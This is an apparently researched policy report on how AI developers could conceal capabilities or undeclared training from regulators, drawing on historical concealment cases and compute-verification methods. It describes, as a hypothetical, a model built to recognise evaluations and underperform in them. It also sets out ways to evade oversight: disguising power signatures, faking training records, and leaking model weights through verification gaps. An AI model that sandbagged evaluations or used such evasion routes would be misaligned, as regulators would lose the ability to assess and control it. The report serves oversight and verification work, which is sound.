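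Being caught can also cost a developer much more if it has a rich parent company. If the EU based its maximum fine of 3% of turnover on Alphabet's roughly $400 billion in annual revenue, the fine would be $12 billion. Even a 5% chance of paying that is an expected cost of $600 million, more than the developer in the example gained from its regulator and rivals combined.

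## Companies and states that hid what they could do

Nobody has caught a frontier developer understating its capabilities, so evidence on how long such a deception can last and what ends it has to come from other companies and from states. Volkswagen and Boeing misled regulators about their products. Britain hid its codebreaking from an enemy, the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme from its treaty partners, and Iraq hid weapons work from international inspectors.

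### Volkswagen's test mode

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for American cars, which had to meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that damage the lungs. In its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the company admitted that managers had realised they couldn't build an engine that met the limits and still attracted enough buyers. They had engineers write software to cheat the emissions test instead.

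Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using published driving patterns. When Volkswagen's software detected one of these patterns, it ran the emissions controls properly. On the road it turned them down, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times as much NOx as the standard allowed. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, used similar software on larger engines to save the fluid that cleans the exhaust, which allowed a smaller tank, more boot space and longer gaps between services.

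Volkswagen deceived the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the California Air Resources Board (CARB) and the buyers of about 590,000 cars. In autumn 2006 some of its engineers raised objections with the head of engine development, who told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012, after some cars had broken down, engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior managers, who told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. Volkswagen then refined the software to check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since drivers don't steer when a car is tested on rollers, and told customers that the update would improve their cars.

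The discovery was partly an accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could emit little NOx, according to slides by CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre the council hired. It therefore chose cars sold in the United States, where the limits were stricter. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) described driving three of these cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

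These measurements showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause. Regulators might have suspected software sooner, since they had caught seven makers of truck engines using similar tricks in 1998. CARB and the EPA ran more tests and asked increasingly detailed questions, and Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults. In March 2015, a year after Volkswagen learned of the road results, CARB approved Audi's larger engines because Audi staff assured it that those engines didn't have the same problem.

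The regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015 managers approved a script for keeping the secret at a meeting with CARB, but the next day an employee disobeyed it and told CARB that the cars controlled emissions differently when tested on rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating two weeks later. Around the same time, about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents, though the company later recovered many of them.

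The engineers had begun work on the software nine years earlier. The American penalties and settlements listed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* add up to $20 billion, or about $34,000 a car, more than many of the cars cost new. Worldwide, the scandal cost the company over €30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025). A German court convicted four former managers in May 2025, and DW reported that one of them, a former department head, received probation.

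A developer could understate its model's capabilities with the method Volkswagen used to make its cars look cleaner than they were. It could build a model that recognises an evaluation and performs worse in it than it does for customers. Like Volkswagen, the developer would be trying to appear below a threshold, even though this means making its model look weaker.

The analogy is weaker for detection. Anyone could buy a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, but a model that a developer uses only internally isn't for sale. A car also pollutes whenever someone drives it, while a model's hacking ability may show up only when a tester knows how to elicit it. A low score from an independent tester is therefore weaker evidence of a developer's honesty than clean exhaust on the road would have been of Volkswagen's.

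### Boeing's flight-control software

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous version, the 737 NG, and they made its nose rise in sharp turns at high speed. Boeing corrected this with MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. One group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided whether the new aircraft was airworthy, and another decided how much extra training 737 pilots would need to fly it.

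The training levels ran from A to E. A pilot could complete Level B in a few hours on a tablet, but Level D generally required a full-flight simulator, which cost millions of dollars. Boeing designed the MAX to need no more than Level B so that airlines already flying the 737 would save money by choosing it over a rival's aircraft.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing had also agreed in 2011 to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if the airline's pilots couldn't fly the two versions interchangeably. If the FAA required simulator training, or more than ten hours of any training, Boeing would also cover the direct cost beyond ten hours. CBS News put the possible cost of simulator training under this one contract at up to $400 million.

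Boeing employees understood the incentive. The committee found a 2013 email in which an employee warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". In December 2014, the chief technical pilot for the MAX wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, he would get the blame for costing the company tens of millions of dollars.

In June 2015 Boeing told the FAA's training group that MCAS could activate only in a sharp, high-speed turn, at roughly 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. This was true at the time. Boeing later lowered the bottom of the range to 20%, so MCAS could work at almost any speed, including take-off and landing speeds. It told the airworthiness group about the change but not the training group, which provisionally chose Level B in August 2016.

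According to Boeing's admissions in a 2021 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, its chief technical pilot saw MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator in November 2016. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Both pilots were responsible for keeping the training group informed, but they didn't correct its mistake. Instead, Boeing asked the group to delete MCAS from its report, saying the system worked only outside normal flight. The FAA published the report in July 2017 with Level B training and no mention of MCAS, and the manuals airlines gave their pilots left it out too.

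The concealment lasted nearly two years, until a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The training group then learned for the first time that MCAS could activate at low speed. The colleague who had succeeded the chief technical pilot told the FAA that he hadn't known either. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, and the United States grounded the model three days later. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS in both crashes.

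Boeing disputes that it hid the system. Its lawyer told the House committee in 2020 that employees had repeatedly identified MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new. This and the admissions can both be true, because the training group knew that MCAS existed but not how much it could do. It is less clear who inside Boeing was to blame. In 2022 a jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the only person prosecutors charged. His defence was that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the change.

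Under the 2021 agreement, Boeing paid about $2.5 billion. Less than 10% of this was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest compensated airlines (Michigan Public, 2021). Prosecutors found in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and a judge rejected a proposed guilty plea (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*). Boeing then agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, and a judge dismissed the charge (Fortune, 2025). Victims' families challenged the dismissal and lost in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). In May 2026, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

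The two settlements total $3.6 billion, nine times the possible cost of the Southwest clause, and the grounding cost Boeing far more. But Boeing paid mainly because two aircraft had crashed, and if the sensors had worked, the training group might never have found out what the company had hidden.

Of the five cases, Boeing's is the closest to an AI developer understating its model's capabilities to stay below a threshold. A system could do more than the regulator believed, and the regulator's mistake kept the product in a cheaper category. Boeing did this by letting an accurate description go out of date, without rigging a test. A developer could do the same by reporting in March that its model broke into 40 networks, training it further until it broke into 60, and leaving the March figure on file. Its engineers might even tell one government office about the improvement but not the office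 that sets the safeguards.

### Codebreaking at Bletchley Park

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read many of the messages that German forces enciphered with the Enigma machine. They built on the work of Polish mathematicians, who had first broken Enigma in 1932. Britain had a reason to hide this from Germany, which could have changed its machines or procedures if it had found out.

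In February 1942, Britain learned how damaging such a change could be when German submarines in the Atlantic began using an Enigma machine with an extra rotor. Bletchley Park could hardly read their messages for the next ten months. Germany had made the change as a precaution, without knowing that Britain was reading its messages.

Using the intelligence was the main threat to the secret, because an enemy that kept losing ships in remote places would eventually ask why. In the Mediterranean, the British often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy they already knew about, so that when the attack came, the crew would assume the aircraft had found them. Early reports attributed decrypted messages to a spy. Special units carried the intelligence to commanders in the field and made sure they didn't keep copies. Commanders were not allowed to act on it unless it could plausibly have come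 from another source. In 1943 British officials worried that the Americans were sinking too many German supply submarines at secret meeting points.

These precautions worked. German officers investigated their losses several times and blamed spies, radar or direction-finding, but remained confident in Enigma. To protect the secret, Britain had to pass up some opportunities to use what it knew. Historians have generally rejected the popular story that Churchill let the Luftwaffe bomb Coventry in 1940 to protect the source. The decrypts had not clearly identified Coventry as the target.

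Britain hid its wartime codebreaking for almost three decades after the Second World War, by which time disclosure did it little harm. The public learned of it chiefly from a 1974 book by Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer who had helped organise the distribution of the decrypts.

Nearly 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park and its outstations by early 1945. If each had a 2% chance of revealing the secret, as in the earlier example of a rigged evaluation, about 200 would have revealed it. For the secret to have a 50% chance of surviving, each person's chance of revealing it would have to be about 1 in 14,000. Most of the staff knew only a small part of the operation, and they had patriotic and legal reasons to keep quiet that an AI company's employees would mostly lack. Even so, one of them, John Cairncross, passed decrypts to the Soviet Union, which had no reason to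 tell Germany.

Green and Long describe how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines during the 1960s and hid its success, fearing that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret to the Soviets, who developed countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability.

An AI developer that secretly uses a powerful internal model faces some of the difficulties the British had. If it suddenly releases better products without hiring more engineers or buying more chips, its competitors may work out why. It can offer another explanation, such as a new training method, or use the model less than it would like.

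### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. At about the same time, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people.

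The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so the risk of discovery was low. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, so the Soviet Union could hope for an advantage as long as the Americans didn't resume work. Some scientists in the Soviet programme later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Reports reached the West through the émigré press within months. American officials suspected a leak from a weapons laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it from meat, so some American scientists found the explanation plausible for years.

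The evidence that could have settled the matter was inside the country. Inhaling anthrax causes different damage from eating it, and two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had quietly kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, led a team that interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. The team reported in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Farther along that line, animals had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. The strip matched the wind direction on a single day, 2 April 1979, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced.

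By then, insiders had exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a much larger effort than Western governments had imagined. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership in private, and their experts visited four institutes in January 1991. They saw equipment that vaccine research didn't explain, but their hosts denied everything. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed and added to Pasechnik's account. That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief during the outbreak there, acknowledged the programme and attributed the outbreak to the military.

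The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about 17 years, starting the day it took effect, and faced almost no consequences. Members could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but none did because Western governments wanted good relations with Gorbachev and then Yeltsin. Russia agreed in 1992 to let foreign experts visit its military laboratories, but those visits never took place.

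### Iraq before 1991, in 1995 and in 2003

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its declared nuclear sites, usually twice a year. In the early 1980s, after Israel had bombed its main reactor, Iraq secretly began trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. The inspectors' job was to check that no declared material had gone missing, and none had. Iraq did the secret work with other material, in places it hadn't declared.

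Iraq's main method of enriching uranium used large electromagnets to separate uranium atoms by weight, as the United States had done during the Second World War before moving to more efficient methods. Much of the technology was in the open literature, and Iraq could make many of the parts itself. Few people were looking for this method, and Western intelligence agencies paid more attention to centrifuges, which required specialised imports.

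The programme lasted about nine years and became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the ceasefire terms gave inspectors far wider powers. An Iraqi engineer who had defected told the Americans about the magnets, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment work within two weeks, and the inspectors then dismantled the programme.

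Iraq concealed its biological weapons for four more years. It had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, which it presented as an animal feed factory. United Nations inspectors visited the site and were suspicious but couldn't prove what it was for. They made more progress with foreign suppliers' sales records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. The inspectors could find only about 22 tonnes.

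Iraq said the growth media were for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate 39 tonnes would have lasted almost two centuries, though growth media keep for only a few years. The media also came in large drums rather than the small packages that hospital laboratories normally buy. Iraqi officials claimed rioters had destroyed the missing 17 tonnes.

An accounting of Iraq's imports led it to admit on 1 July 1995 that it had made biological agents, though it denied putting them in weapons. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq admitted only after his defection that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and it then handed over a huge collection of documents. It remained under economic sanctions throughout, partly because nobody could trust its declarations.

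Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991, which seems to have been true. But Iraq had done much of this secretly, without inspectors or proper records, so it couldn't prove how much it had destroyed.

This contributed to the mistaken belief in 2003 that Iraq still had stockpiles of banned weapons. In February the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had failed to account for its anthrax and could have made 25,000 litres of it. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, warned the Council not to assume that unaccounted-for weapons existed. The United States and its allies invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which they sent to find the weapons, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991. A US presidential commission found that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost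 all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

A gap in Iraq's accounts suggested the right conclusion in 1995 but the wrong one in 2003. Suppose an analyst in 1995 thinks there is a 50% chance that Iraq has made biological weapons. If it has, there is a 95% chance that this much growth media will be missing. If it hasn't, the chance is only 5%. Discovering the gap should raise the analyst's estimate to 95%.

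In 2003 the two main possibilities were that Iraq had hidden its old weapons stocks or had secretly destroyed them, and either would leave a gap in the records. To use invented numbers, suppose analysts thought it 50% likely that the stocks were hidden, and that a gap was 95% likely if they were hidden and 80% likely if they had been secretly destroyed. Finding the gap should then have raised the analysts' estimate to only 54%. Iraq's earlier lies gave them good reason to start with a high estimate, but the gap itself should have raised it only slightly.

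Suspects can also find it hard to give an innocent or partly innocent explanation. Iraqi scientists later told the survey group that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and had been too frightened to admit it. In an AI company, unexplained chip use could come from a secret model or from failed experiments that a manager would rather not discuss.

### What gave them away

| Case | Who was deceived | How long | What gave it away | What it cost |
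|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | US regulators and buyers | 9 years | Independent road tests, then an employee | $20 billion in the US, over €30 billion worldwide |
| Boeing | The FAA's training group | 2 years | A fatal crash | $3.6 billion in settlements, plus the grounding |
| Bletchley Park | Germany, then the public | 5 years of war, almost 30 of peace | Insiders' books | Missed chances to use the intelligence |
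| Soviet biological weapons | Other treaty members | 17 years | An outbreak, then defectors | No formal penalty |
| Iraqi enrichment | The IAEA | 9 years | Defeat in war, a defector and wider inspections | Loss of the programme |
| Iraqi biological weapons | UN inspectors | 4 years after the war | Import records, then a defector | Longer sanctions and lasting distrust |

Routine checks didn't expose any of them. Volkswagen's cars passed the laboratory test, the IAEA found the declared uranium in place, and Germany's own investigations cleared Enigma. Detection relied instead on evidence that the deceiver hadn't prepared for, such as exhaust measured on an ordinary road or a supplier's sales records.

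Such evidence usually raised suspicion but didn't settle the matter, because there was an innocent explanation. Volkswagen blamed driving patterns, the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat, and Iraq blamed rioters. It took an insider to confirm what had happened. Volkswagen's employee spoke up 17 months after the company learned of the road tests, while Pasechnik defected ten years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak. One reason for the difference is that CARB could repeat the tests and refuse to certify new cars, whereas Western governments couldn't examine the laboratory and had no comparable threat.

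Insiders took much longer to expose secrets than you would expect from how many of them knew. Volkswagen's engineers raised objections with their managers in 2006, but none of them alerted American regulators for almost nine years. An AI developer's staff might similarly argue about a misleading evaluation internally without telling anyone outside the company.

The size of the penalty depended on who had been deceived and what harm followed. Courts could fine Volkswagen and Boeing, but nobody could fine the Soviet Union, and the governments it had deceived chose not to pursue the matter.

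These patterns all come from deceptions that people eventually discovered, which probably makes discovery look more likely than it is. Suppose 100 companies are hiding something. Fifty are careless and each have a 20% chance of exposure per year, and the other fifty are careful and each have a 1% chance. After ten years, about 45 of the careless companies and 5 of the careful ones will have been exposed. A historian who studied only those 50 would conclude that companies that hide things are nearly always careless, even though about 45 of the 50 still undiscovered would be careful.

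There is a smaller bias in the other direction. Historians are unlikely to write about a false figure that an inspector caught in its first month and the company quietly corrected, so ordinary audits may work better than a list of famous scandals suggests.

Nobody knows how many cases were never discovered or were quickly corrected, so these five can't show how often concealment succeeds. They are better evidence of what can expose it, though that evidence is also incomplete. The same table drawn up in 1970 would have left out Bletchley Park, because its work was still secret.

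## Compute accounting

In compute accounting, an inspector works out how much computing a developer's chips could have done, subtracts the work the developer has declared, and asks what happened to the rest. If a developer had trained a powerful model but told its regulator that no such model existed, the chip time used for training would be unaccounted for. United Nations inspectors used the same arithmetic on Iraq's growth media.

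Chips are the easiest input to count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares them with a developer's other inputs. Datasets and algorithms take up so little space that a developer could keep them almost anywhere. Electricity and water are harder to hide, but factories and towns use them too. High-end AI chips have relatively few other uses, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them running for months. Counting chips therefore works best for large projects, since a run on a few hundred chips would be indistinguishable from measurement error.

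### Counting operations

The total computing that a group of chips does is

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers apply this formula to each customer, using billing and usage records.

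Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Together they do about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. An inspector can count the chips and the days and look up the peak speed, but has to estimate the utilisation. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and how well the engineers have programmed the hardware.

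Even if the inspector can narrow utilisation to between 35% and 45%, the total could be anything from 2.7 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26 operations. The difference, about 7.8 × 10^25, is nearly eight times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so comparing totals can't rule out several undeclared runs of that size, each of which this cluster could complete in about three days. A larger run is harder to hide, because a run of 10^26 would go unnoticed only if the inspector's estimate of utilisation were wrong by about 13 percentage points.

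The inspector could instead assume that the developer did its declared work as efficiently as possible, so that it gains nothing by claiming its chips were slow. Suppose the best achievable utilisation is 45%. At that rate, the declared 3.1 × 10^26 operations should have taken 192 million chip-hours, but the chips ran for 216 million. The other 24 million would be enough for another 3.9 × 10^25 operations. In this example, though, the developer was honest, and its chips ran at 40% utilisation, which accounts for the extra chip-hours.

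Baker and colleagues suggest reducing such false alarms by estimating how efficient developers are in practice and helping inefficient ones improve. A regulator would presumably still have to tolerate some gap, which would leave room for a small undeclared run.

### Operations done twice

Chips also repeat some calculations during training, because recalculating an intermediate result can be quicker than fetching it from memory. Engineers therefore distinguish between model FLOP, which count each operation once, and hardware FLOP, which count every operation the chips perform, including repeats.

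Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^25 model FLOP, and sensors suggest that its chips did 1.5 × 10^25 hardware FLOP. The extra 5 × 10^24 might all be repeated calculations, or some of it might have gone into another model. If the inspector accepted a ratio of 1.5 from everyone, a developer whose run needed a ratio of only 1.1 could use 4 × 10^24 hardware FLOP on another model and stay within the accepted ratio.

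A regulator could cap the ratio. The strictest cap would ban all repetition, which Baker and colleagues say would make training substantially less efficient. The inspector could also run part of the declared code, measure how much repetition it involves, and use that figure for the run instead of the general allowance.

### Four things to check

Counting operations is only part of the job. Baker and colleagues divide it into four checks:

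- The developer did the work it declared, and the declared models and outputs came from that work.
- The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
- The declarations account for all large-scale computing in the developer's known data centres.
- The developer has no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips.

A developer with something to hide would choose to face only the check least likely to catch it. If three of the checks would each catch 90% of violations and the fourth only 20%, the system would catch about 20%.

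Baker and colleagues mainly had rival governments in mind. A regulator checking a company has an easier task, because it can usually trust the chipmaker's specifications and get a court order to enter a building. One government inspecting another would have to consider that the chips might be rigged.

### Re-running declared work

A developer could hide an undeclared run by overstating how much computing its declared work used. An inspector can check the claim by repeating part of that work. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The inspector picks some pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them with the declared data and code, and sees whether the result roughly matches the later checkpoint.

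Suppose a run has 1,000 such segments and the developer has invented the records for 10% of them. An inspector who repeats 30 segments has a 96% chance of picking at least one invented one. But those 30 segments are 3% of the run, and repeating that much of the 90-day run described above would take 1,000 chips about nine months.

An inspector who picks an invented segment may not recognise it. Chips introduce small random differences, so an honest developer's results won't always match exactly, and researchers have shown that some records of training can be faked. There are defences against the known methods, such as requiring the developer to process its training data in a verifiably random order. Baker and colleagues note that tests of these defences have been limited and that someone might find a new way to fake records.

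Re-running also requires access to the model's weights, training data and code, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. The usual proposal is a separate cluster that both sides secure. The inspector supplies and operates the machines, while the developer controls what information leaves the cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order" and lists it among the things governments would have to start building early.

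The inspector could use the same cluster to check a declared model's properties, for example by running capability evaluations. Re-running part of the training would help show that this was the model the developer had trained, not a weaker substitute. The inspector would still have to elicit the model's best performance.

Some AI chips support Confidential Computing, another way to test a model without exposing it. Each side encrypts its material, and the chip decrypts it only for a program that both have approved, so the developer doesn't see the test questions and the inspector doesn't see the weights. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

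### Measuring what known data centres do

An inspector who trusts the declarations still needs to know whether the same chips did anything else. Power use offers some evidence, because it rises and falls regularly during training. In each step, the chips calculate intensively and then exchange results, which uses less power. In a large run, this cycle repeats about once a second.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a single meter on a whole data centre could detect this rhythm. If the developer did not try to hide its training, their method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but the method still detected at least 87% of runs from a full day of readings.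 In small experiments, this disguise increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. A run that would otherwise take 10^25 operations would therefore take between 1.9 and 3.7 × 10^25 if hidden this way.

The power readings were all simulated, so these figures may not hold in a real data centre. A meter of this kind also responds to anything whose power use has a similar rhythm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

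Sensors closer to the chips can pick up more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing into one Nvidia chip for 23.4 hours. Earlier researchers had trained software on examples of the activity they wanted to catch. That software was about 97% accurate, but its detection rate fell as low as 43% for some disguises missing from its training examples. Kimpson's software instead used only recordings of permitted work, such as answering users' requests, and flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 bursts of model training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

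This is the best experimental result so far for monitoring a chip from outside, but it comes from one chip running a very small model. At that false-alarm rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips. The method also depends on a reliable recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that a corrupted recording could make the software miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

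Both methods are most useful in data centres that a developer says it uses only to serve customers. Where the developer openly trains models, an inspector who detects training learns nothing new and still needs to know whether it is the declared run or another one.

Network taps could copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, so that an inspector could compare it with the data the declared work should produce. The strongest versions would need to tap connections built into the chips' packaging, which would require redesigning the hardware.

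The chips could also keep records themselves, using built-in security features to sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. In principle this shows more than any outside sensor can, but researchers have repeatedly broken such features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Fixing a flaw in the hardware itself could mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million would cost $120 billion.

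Another approach is to make undeclared training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry answers to users, but not the far larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. The inspector would need physical access but not access to the developer's code. This would suit only data centres that the developer doesn't need for training.

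### A fingerprint of everything that leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes recording all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on its external connections would turn each batch of data into a short code called a hash, or fingerprint. Any change to the data would change the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash.

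The inspector receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random. For each one, the developer sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same hash. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record.

Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. The hashes travel to the inspector over optical fibre, and a simple splitter gives the developer a copy, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving. Both sides also help generate random numbers, which the device uses to overwrite parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages.

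Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year's data from a data centre with 100,000 chips answering users' questions would take at most 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

Nobody has built the device, and the only test was a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. The data centre in the example would send out roughly 8,000 times as much. Speed may not be the main obstacle, though, because commercial equipment already performs each step at high speed.

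A more serious limitation is that the device monitors what leaves the building, so an undeclared run could go unnoticed as long as its results stayed inside. All outgoing data must also pass through the device, which depends on good physical security. Because a model's answers can vary slightly when an inspector repeats the work, the check has to allow small differences. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a developer could use those differences to hide and send an entire large model out of a big data centre in under three days. Software that makes answers exactly repeatable would close most of this gap, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published some.

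Small leaks matter more if a developer is using a secret model for its own research, because the model's most valuable output might be a page of ideas for improving the next model. Something that short could get through almost any remaining gap.

### Finding data centres nobody declared

Monitoring known data centres achieves little if the developer has an undeclared one. Satellite images can show new buildings and power lines, and infrared images can show heat from computers. Data centres also need specialised cooling and electrical equipment, so suppliers' documents may point to an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues treat all of these as leads for inspectors to follow up, because a determined operator could build underground or disguise the site.

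Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should focus on tracking chips, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could start with the factories' output and follow samples of chips until their owners scrap them.

Suppose a developer has bought a million chips and secretly moved 5,000 of them to another site. Those 5,000 could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about two months at 40% utilisation. An inspector who asked to see 100 chips, picked at random, would have a 39% chance of asking for at least one of the missing ones. With 1,000 chips, the chance would be over 99%. The inspector would need to get the list of chips from someone other than the developer, because the developer's own list might leave out the missing 5,000.

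### Why suppliers' reports are worth more

Tax authorities have the same problem when the person they are checking supplies the list. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The authorities thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The audits showed that people had evaded tax on roughly 40% of the income that only they reported, but on well below 1% of the income that an employer or bank also reported.

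The following year, the authorities sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit. Recipients declared more of the income that only they reported, but the letters had no effect on income that someone else also reported. Recipients presumably knew the tax office already had those figures and would notice a difference.

Chipmakers could report how many chips they sold to each developer, and cloud providers could report how many each developer rented and for how long. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cloud providers already collect data that covers the main things a regulator would want to monitor. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that cloud providers would also have to compare their records, because a customer could divide its work between several of them.

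These reports would supply most of the formula's inputs (the number of chips, their peak speed and how long they ran) from a source other than the developer. Utilisation would still depend heavily on what the developer said, so a regulator with few inspectors should assign them to check utilisation.

Companies that supply computing to AI developers are often less independent of them than a Danish bank is of its customers. Google DeepMind trains its models on chips that Google designs, in data centres that Google runs, so a report from Google would be little better than a self-report. Microsoft has rented computing to OpenAI while owning a large share of the company. Even so, if the supplier also reports, a developer that wants to understate its computing use has to persuade a second company to falsify its records, and more people would then know about it. Penalizing suppliers for false reports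 would make them less willing to help.

### What is ready, and what it would expose

| Method | State in December 2026 | What the developer has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' sales, billing and usage records | Usable now | How much computing it has, and when it used it |
| Visits to count chips | Usable now | Access to its buildings |
| Satellite and infrared images | Usable now, as leads | Nothing it can easily withhold |
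| Meter on a whole data centre | Tested in simulation | Rough timing of its work |
| Current sensors on chips | Tested on one chip | Detailed patterns of activity |
| Re-running declared work | Tested in small experiments | Weights, data and code, inside a secure cluster |
| Fingerprinting all traffic | Designed and simulated | Hashes, and stored traffic when challenged |
| Security features in chips | On sale, but not secure enough | Code and data, in protected form |

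The methods that work now can establish how many chips a developer has and roughly how long they ran. They could expose a large undeclared run, particularly one that used most of a cluster for weeks. Methods for finding smaller runs, or for confirming what the chips were doing, still need development. Baker and colleagues also include whistleblowing and staff interviews among their methods, and these need little new technology.

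Methods that reveal more to inspectors also tend to put more of the developer's secrets at risk. Storing a year of traffic for inspectors would also conflict with some AI companies' offers not to keep their customers' data. Competitors could use even a list of chip purchases to work out when the next large model was due, so suppliers would need to report to the regulator in confidence.

Since unexplained chip time can have an innocent cause, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation. If they don't get a convincing one, they could investigate further, demand more intrusive checks, or temporarily stop the chips.

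If the developer had trained a secret model, the regulator could use the unaccounted-for chip time to estimate roughly how much computing went into it. Inferring the model's abilities from that estimate is a separate problem, and the regulator would still have to test the model to find out what it could do.

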